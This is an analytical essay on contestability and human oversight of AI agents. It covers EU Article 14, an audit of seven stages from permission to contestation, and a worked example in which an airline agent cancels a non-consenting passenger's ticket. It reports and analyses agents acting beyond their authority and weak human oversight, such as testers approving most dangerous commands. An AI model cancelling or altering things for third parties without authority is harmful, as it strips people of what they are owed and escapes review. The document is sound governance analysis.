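### Effective oversight as a legal standard

Defenders of the European rules can answer that Green's criticism applies best to laws that only require a person to be present. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the Court of Appeal refused to treat Uber's two reviewers as sufficient just because they existed. On this view, the failures Green describes are breaches of the law rather than flaws in it, and an employer whose recruiters approve everything is breaking the law.

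This answer is right about the law's aim, but it depends on someone proving the breach. The District Court and the Court of Appeal heard much the same description of Uber's procedure and reached opposite results. Neither had measured evidence of how well the reviewers worked. In the Amsterdam case, the gap in the evidence counted against Uber. A company that keeps better records of interviews and second opinions might win even if its reviewers catch no more errors than Uber's.

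Article 14 leaves a similar loophole because it lists what a system must enable people to do, not what they must achieve. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could read each dangerous command, reject it and stop the agent, yet they rejected only about one in seven. A provider could argue that the testers had everything Article 14 requires, while a regulator could reply that such oversight is not effective. The regulator's reading better fits the article's stated aim of reducing risks, but until a court adopts it, companies can choose the provider's.

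Human review may also help people accept a system's decisions, apart from any errors it catches. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people accept being governed by a system only if they recognise its power as rightful, and that accuracy alone doesn't achieve this. They also need reasons they can follow and a credible review, which for Abiri means published timelines and an impartial reviewer who has access to the relevant information and can correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. A symbolic review would also fall short, since people who discover that nobody listened have little reason to accept the result.

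A review that the affected person requests is also easier to do well than routine oversight. A member of Uber's risk team who looks through hundreds of alerts has to find the mistaken ones herself, with little besides the software's data. A driver who appeals tells her which case to examine and what is wrong with it, and can send a photograph of the closed road. But the driver can do this only if Uber gives a reason for the suspension. Green's evidence mostly concerns routine oversight, so it is a weaker argument against a right to review than against relying on an overseer to notice every error.

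## Designs for contesting an agent's action

The Uber drivers knew which company had closed their accounts, but someone affected by an AI agent may not know that an agent was involved, which of its actions caused the problem, or whom to ask. Whether they can find out depends largely on what the agent's developers and operators set up before it acted.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent saves its user time because she doesn't have to watch every step, but someone still has to decide what it may do, notice when it goes wrong and repair the damage. The less she watches, the more accountability depends on the software and procedures around the agent, such as its permissions, logs, pause points and complaints process. If these only record what the agent did, the user still has to check its work, often too late to prevent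 harm.

### Seven stages of one action

Shi and DiFranzo recommend following a single action from its authorisation to any later complaint, instead of listing a product's safety features. Such a list might show that an agent keeps logs, asks for approval and has an undo command. But if the agent asks for approval only before deleting files, and the undo command restores only files, the agent can send a message to the wrong person without approval, and the user can't undo it.

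They divide the path of an action into seven stages. To see how well the public record covers these stages, they examined 63 documents about agents and related systems, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. The last two columns show how many documents described each stage clearly and how many described it partly.

| Stage | What people should be able to find out | Clearly | Partly |
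|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and which people and resources it covered | 17 | 38 |
| Action | Which use of a tool changed something | 40 | 15 |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to its effect | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint | Where someone could still have stopped it | 6 | 40 |
| Validation | What independent evidence checked it | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | How someone can undo or repair the effect | 2 | 38 |
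| Contestation | How an affected person can obtain a review | 1 | 28 |

Most of the documents specified which tools an agent could use, but only one explained how a person could challenge what a system had done, and it was a general design framework rather than a description of an agent. Many others mentioned human review or rollback without giving details. For instance, a document might state that a person reviews payments, but not whether this happens before the money leaves the account.

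The audit measures what the documents describe, so it can't show whether companies have these controls or whether the controls work. Shi and DiFranzo used a purposive sample of sources with enough technical detail to analyse. Each document had to describe at least one mechanism through which the software governs an agent's actions, which made high counts for tools and traces likely from the start. Researchers also have little reason to describe a complaints desk in a paper, and companies may describe theirs in terms of service that the sample didn't cover. One researcher did the main coding, and the paper reports no independent check of it.

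Other evidence also suggests that developers publish little about their safeguards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products, which found that fewer than 20% of agent developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10% report external safety evaluations.

### A cancelled ticket, stage by stage

Suppose Tom has booked two tickets to Lisbon, one for himself and one for his colleague Ana, at €240 each. Six weeks before departure his plans change, and he tells the airline's service agent, "Cancel my Lisbon booking." The agent, which Ana has never dealt with, cancels both tickets and refunds €480 to Tom's card.

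Tom can open the booking because he paid for it, so the software lets him cancel everything in it, including Ana's ticket. Shi and DiFranzo warn that access to a customer's account doesn't imply authority over every traveller. The airline could allow the agent to cancel only the ticket of the person asking, so that cancelling Ana's would require her consent.

The command that cancelled two tickets is the action that matters. If the agent's closing message mentions only "your Lisbon booking", a reader can't tell that Ana lost her seat. The trace therefore has to connect Tom's request, the cancellation policy in force that day, the command and the change to each ticket.

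At a checkpoint, the agent has to tell Tom what the cancellation will do before carrying it out. If it says "This will cancel two tickets, yours and Ana's" instead of just asking "Shall I proceed?", Tom has a chance to notice the mistake. He may still click without reading, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a legal standard of care for agents' developers, would require an agent to describe any act that is irreversible or affects a third party, and to get confirmation before doing it. This would cover the cancellation, but Ana would still have no say if Tom were the one who confirmed it.

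To validate a command, a separate program could compare the name of the person asking with the names on the tickets and block the command if they differ. It would have to take the ticket names from the reservation system, because the agent's summary might mention only one booking. Asking the model to check its own work would help less, since it could misread "my booking" the same way twice.

The remedy Ana needs depends on how soon someone notices the problem. If someone notices within an hour, the airline can probably restore her ticket. After four weeks, it may have sold the seat, and the cheapest replacement may cost €410. A refund of €240 would leave her €170 short, and the airline has already paid that €240 to Tom. An adequate remedy would be a seat on the original flight or a replacement at the airline's expense.

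Contestation starts with notice, because otherwise Ana may learn of the cancellation at the airport. The airline could send her a message like this one:

> On 3 March, our automated assistant cancelled your ticket to Lisbon at the request of the person who booked it. If you did not agree to this, you can contact us and quote reference 7F-2291. You do not need the booker's login. A member of staff will reply within 24 hours and can restore your seat or book you another.

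Ana now knows what happened, who is responsible and how to object, and the reviewer has the authority to help her. The reference number, an "action identifier" in Shi and DiFranzo's terms, lets staff find the cancellation without showing Ana the rest of Tom's conversation.

### A complete log and no remedy

Suppose instead that the airline keeps a perfect log but has set up nothing else for passengers like Ana. She discovers the cancellation when she tries to check in, and phones the airline. The employee can see every step but, for privacy reasons, may discuss the booking only with Tom.

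Even if a supervisor agrees to check the log, they will find that the account holder asked for a cancellation and that the airline's policy allows account holders to cancel. The agent made no mistake by that standard. Ana objects that the policy shouldn't let Tom cancel her ticket, but the call centre can neither change the policy nor give her a seat.

The airline may also have deleted the evidence. If it keeps logs for only 30 days, none will remain when she checks in six weeks later. Keeping all logs for years would create a privacy risk, because they contain every customer's messages and payment details. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting retention periods by type of action and preserving the relevant records once a dispute begins. For a cancelled flight, the airline could count the period from the departure date, when a passenger who received no notice will probably find out.

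### From one decision to a series of actions

*Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) describes contestable systems as ones that stay open and responsive to disputes throughout their life cycle. In this approach, called contestable AI by design, designers include ways to challenge a system when they first build it, instead of adding a complaints form after release. The approach combines five system features with six practices for the people who develop and run the system.

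It was developed for automated decisions, such as refusing someone a benefit, where an identifiable person receives one result. An agent's run is harder to contest because later actions build on earlier ones. Suppose Tom had used an office agent that cancelled the tickets, then gave up Ana's hotel room and told the conference organiser she wasn't coming. The right-hand column shows how each feature would have to change for agents.

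| Feature | For one decision | For a series of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second system checks the decision and refers disagreements to a person | The check runs before each consequential action, while the next ones can still be stopped |
| Interactive control | An employee corrects or overrides the result | An employee pauses the run and corrects the assumption behind the remaining steps |
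| Explanations | The organisation explains how it reached the decision and why it considers it justified | Ana receives an account of the three actions that concerned her, out of perhaps 40 |
| Requests for human review | A person with the authority to change the decision hears the objection | The reviewer also follows up the effects at the hotel and the conference |
| Tools for outside scrutiny | Outsiders can examine documentation and performance figures | The figures include how often each type of action affects someone other than the user |

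The practices begin before developers build the system, when they assess possible harms and decide what people must be able to contest. Developers then involve the people it will affect and let them dispute its aims and assumptions, which the literature calls an agonistic approach. They test the system before release and monitor it afterwards, using complaints to find faults. They also train the people who work with it or are subject to it, and allow outside bodies to inspect it.

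Developers have to rely more on monitoring when the system is an agent. They can't test every sequence of steps an agent might choose, and they often can't invite the affected people to take part in the design because nobody knows in advance who they will be. A passengers' association could speak for people like Ana while the airline designs its agent, but it is harder to say who should speak for everyone an office agent might email.

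A series of actions also leaves less time for review. A refused loan stays refused during review, so a two-week wait may be acceptable. But if an agent keeps acting on the belief that Ana isn't travelling, her position may get worse every hour. An objection would therefore have to stop further actions that concern her before anyone decides who is right. But if it stopped the whole run, anybody could disable a company's agent by complaining, so it should pause only the actions affected by the dispute.

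These are design ideas rather than proven remedies. Alfrink and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had evaluated little of this knowledge with practitioners.

### Undo and limits on damage

*GoEX* (2024), an early proposal, describes software that carries out a language model's actions, then lets the user check the results and undo them. The software also limits the harm an action can do ("damage confinement"). Checking a result can be easier than judging a command in advance. For example, a user can see that a folder has disappeared even if she couldn't have predicted this from the script that removed it.

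The user still has to notice the problem, and programmers in the silent-defect experiment often didn't. The user also has to want to reverse the action. Tom, for example, has no reason to restore Ana's ticket, because he has his refund.

An undo command can also work and still leave the harm in place. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of restoring a file after a release based on it has gone out to the public. They therefore want developers to state, for each type of action, whether its consequences can be reversed, paused or compensated for, or whether none of these is possible.

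For example, if an agent emails confidential prices to a client, deleting the message from the sender's mailbox doesn't remove the client's copy. A second email can correct a false statement, but the client will still know the prices. The agent's operator can only reduce the risk of such a disclosure before the email is sent.

One way is to hold each email for ten minutes before sending it. Suppose the user looks at the outbox once an hour, and a mistaken email is equally likely to enter it at any time. The chance that she looks before it leaves is

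10 ÷ 60 ≈ 17%.

Holding each email for an hour would guarantee the user a chance to stop it, but would make the agent useless for urgent messages. Another way to limit harm is to cap how many emails the agent can send. If a faulty agent tries to write to 5,000 customers but can send only 50 emails an hour, a user who notices within an hour can keep the damage to 50 customers. The cap does not protect those 50, and it does not help when a single message does all the harm.

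The decision to check an action before or after it happens should therefore depend on how far people can repair its effects. Shi and DiFranzo argue that actions that are harder to repair need more evidence and independent review beforehand. Such checks might be rare, since very few of the tool calls in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible.

But the software would have to recognise these actions, and checking only whether an action is irreversible is not enough. The cancellation of Ana's ticket was reversible for a while, so it would have gone through without a prompt. *Acting with AI* also requires confirmation for actions that affect third parties, involve significant sums of money or have legal consequences. It adds that a single permission prompt at setup provides little oversight of an agent that runs on a schedule for weeks, because the user approves the agent before anyone knows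 what it will do.

### Identifying the action and the agent

An action identifier only helps someone who knows which organisation to contact. Ana can use one because she knows the airline, but Scott Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent that had written about him. He needed an agent identifier, which links an agent to the person or company responsible for it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that the recipient of an agent's email may not know an AI system is involved. The email could end with a notice that an agent sent it, the name of the person or company the agent acted for, and a reference number.

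Informing everyone is harder when an agent has access to many of a company's systems. If it wrongly marks an employee as having left, other programs may close her accounts, stop her pay and reassign her clients. Each program logs a routine change, and there may be no record in these logs that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo propose identifiers that stay attached to an action across systems, so that someone who complains to payroll can be directed to the original mistake. The suppliers of all these programs would have to support the same identifier, and someone would have to take responsibility for correcting the mistake and every change that followed from it.

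An identifier could also carry information about the agent's authority. Shi and DiFranzo cite work on authenticated delegation, in which an agent's authority is limited in scope, auditable and revocable. A hotel could then check whether Tom's agent may cancel Ana's room as well as Tom's, instead of assuming that anyone with the booking number may cancel both.

An operator who wants to stay hidden could still leave out the identifier or copy someone else's. Identifiers work only if websites and email services verify them and restrict agents without one. Publishing operators' names could also expose private individuals to harassment. A registry could keep names confidential and release them only in serious disputes, but someone would have to run it and decide which disputes qualify.

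A verified name helps someone begin to contest an agent's action, but the operator may still hold most of the evidence, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

### Who contests AI systems, and how organisations resist

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 public disputes over AI and other algorithmic systems, using news reports, official statements and legal documents. Most of the systems produced scores, matches or text instead of carrying out tasks, so the disputes are only a rough guide to what people harmed by agents can expect.

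The researchers found four groups that contest AI: affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers and professional bodies, and regulators. In their table of 43 cases, only two list affected individuals acting without any of the other groups. In one, an Air Canada customer won compensation after relying on a chatbot's wrong information about fares. The other, a dispute over biometric data collected at a McDonald's drive-through, brought little or no change. The table probably understates how often people succeed alone, because complaints resolved quietly don't make the news. Still, it suggests that a dispute serious enough to attract attention usually takes more than one person's effort.

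Organisations resisted in six ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Denying or playing down harm | The robotaxi company Cruise at first left out of its report to regulators that a car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that people whose home care it had cut must exhaust administrative remedies before going to court |
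| Justifying the system | Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an algorithm that graded school-leavers "robust" |
| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding little or delaying | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit |

Good records can weaken some of these responses. If the cancellation notice names the airline as responsible, the airline will find it harder to blame the software. If the trace shows two cancelled tickets, the airline can't easily deny that Ana lost hers. But the airline controls the trace and may withhold it.

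In the Idaho case, the state wouldn't reveal its formula, so the plaintiffs argued that it had denied them a fair opportunity to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement, but by 2026, 14 years after the dispute began, the state had still not fully carried it out. In Britain, the government abandoned the grading algorithm in the same year it was used. The harm was immediate, everyone knew who had caused it, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead.

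Pi and colleagues conclude that clear evidence of who caused the harm matters most at first, and the power to enforce a decision matters most after someone wins. Identifiers and logs mainly help provide the evidence. The study compared selected cases, so it can't establish how much each factor contributed. Still, it suggests that Ana's position would be much stronger if a regulator or court could enforce the reviewer's decision, as some of the European rules on review allow.

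### Complaint procedures that change little

A company might also welcome a complaint procedure because it makes an agent seem acceptable without changing how the agent behaves. Suppose the airline's agent wrongly cancels 400 fellow passengers' tickets a year. Forty of them complain, and the reviewers find them all seats. The airline can truthfully advertise that it upholds all justified complaints, but the other 360 passengers get nothing and the agent will repeat the mistake next year. Barring the agent from cancelling other people's tickets without their consent would prevent all 400 cases.

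In the 43 disputes, individuals often received a remedy without a change to the system, or the system changed without a remedy for them. According to the published table, organisations abandoned the disputed system or practice in 16 cases, while affected people received compensation or had their previous position restored in seven. Some of the disputes were never about compensation, so the two figures aren't success rates. Character.AI restricted minors' use of its companion chatbots before any of the individual lawsuits against it had been resolved. Arkansas, by contrast, at one stage helped particular plaintiffs while it defended its system.

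Abiri identifies a deeper limit in the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews some of Meta's decisions about what people may post. Its reasoned opinions can make those decisions less arbitrary, but in Abiri's view they can justify only how Meta uses its power over public debate, not why a private company should have that power. Similarly, Ana's reviewer can restore a seat but can't decide whether the airline should let an agent cancel tickets.

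People can get better results individually while losing collective influence. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compared the history of spam filters with that of ad blockers, recommendation systems and automated financial advisers. Spam filters gave people much cleaner inboxes, but their organised capacity to challenge how companies filter email collapsed. Four chosen histories can't show that agents will develop in the same way, and many people may consider a clean inbox worth the loss. But the spam case shows that user satisfaction is poor evidence that anyone can still contest the rules.

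These objections are strongest against a procedure that ends once the complainant has her seat. Without any procedure, Ana would be worse off, and the airline might never hear of the problem. Her complaint could also help other passengers if the airline had to search its log for similar cancellations, contact everyone affected and correct the agent's permissions. The airline could also publish how many complaints it received, how many it upheld and what it changed afterward, so that outsiders could see whether the same mistake kept happening.

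Some of the rules are beyond any one airline's control. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 and later gave to the Agentic AI Foundation. Gamba and colleagues report that companies providing AI platforms make up the foundation's governing board, while organisations representing users or the public have no formal standing. They think the standard is young enough to change. Its governing body could, for instance, help decide whether an action's identifier passes from one company's system to the next. That would determine whether someone like Ana could trace a lost hotel room back to the agent that gave it up.
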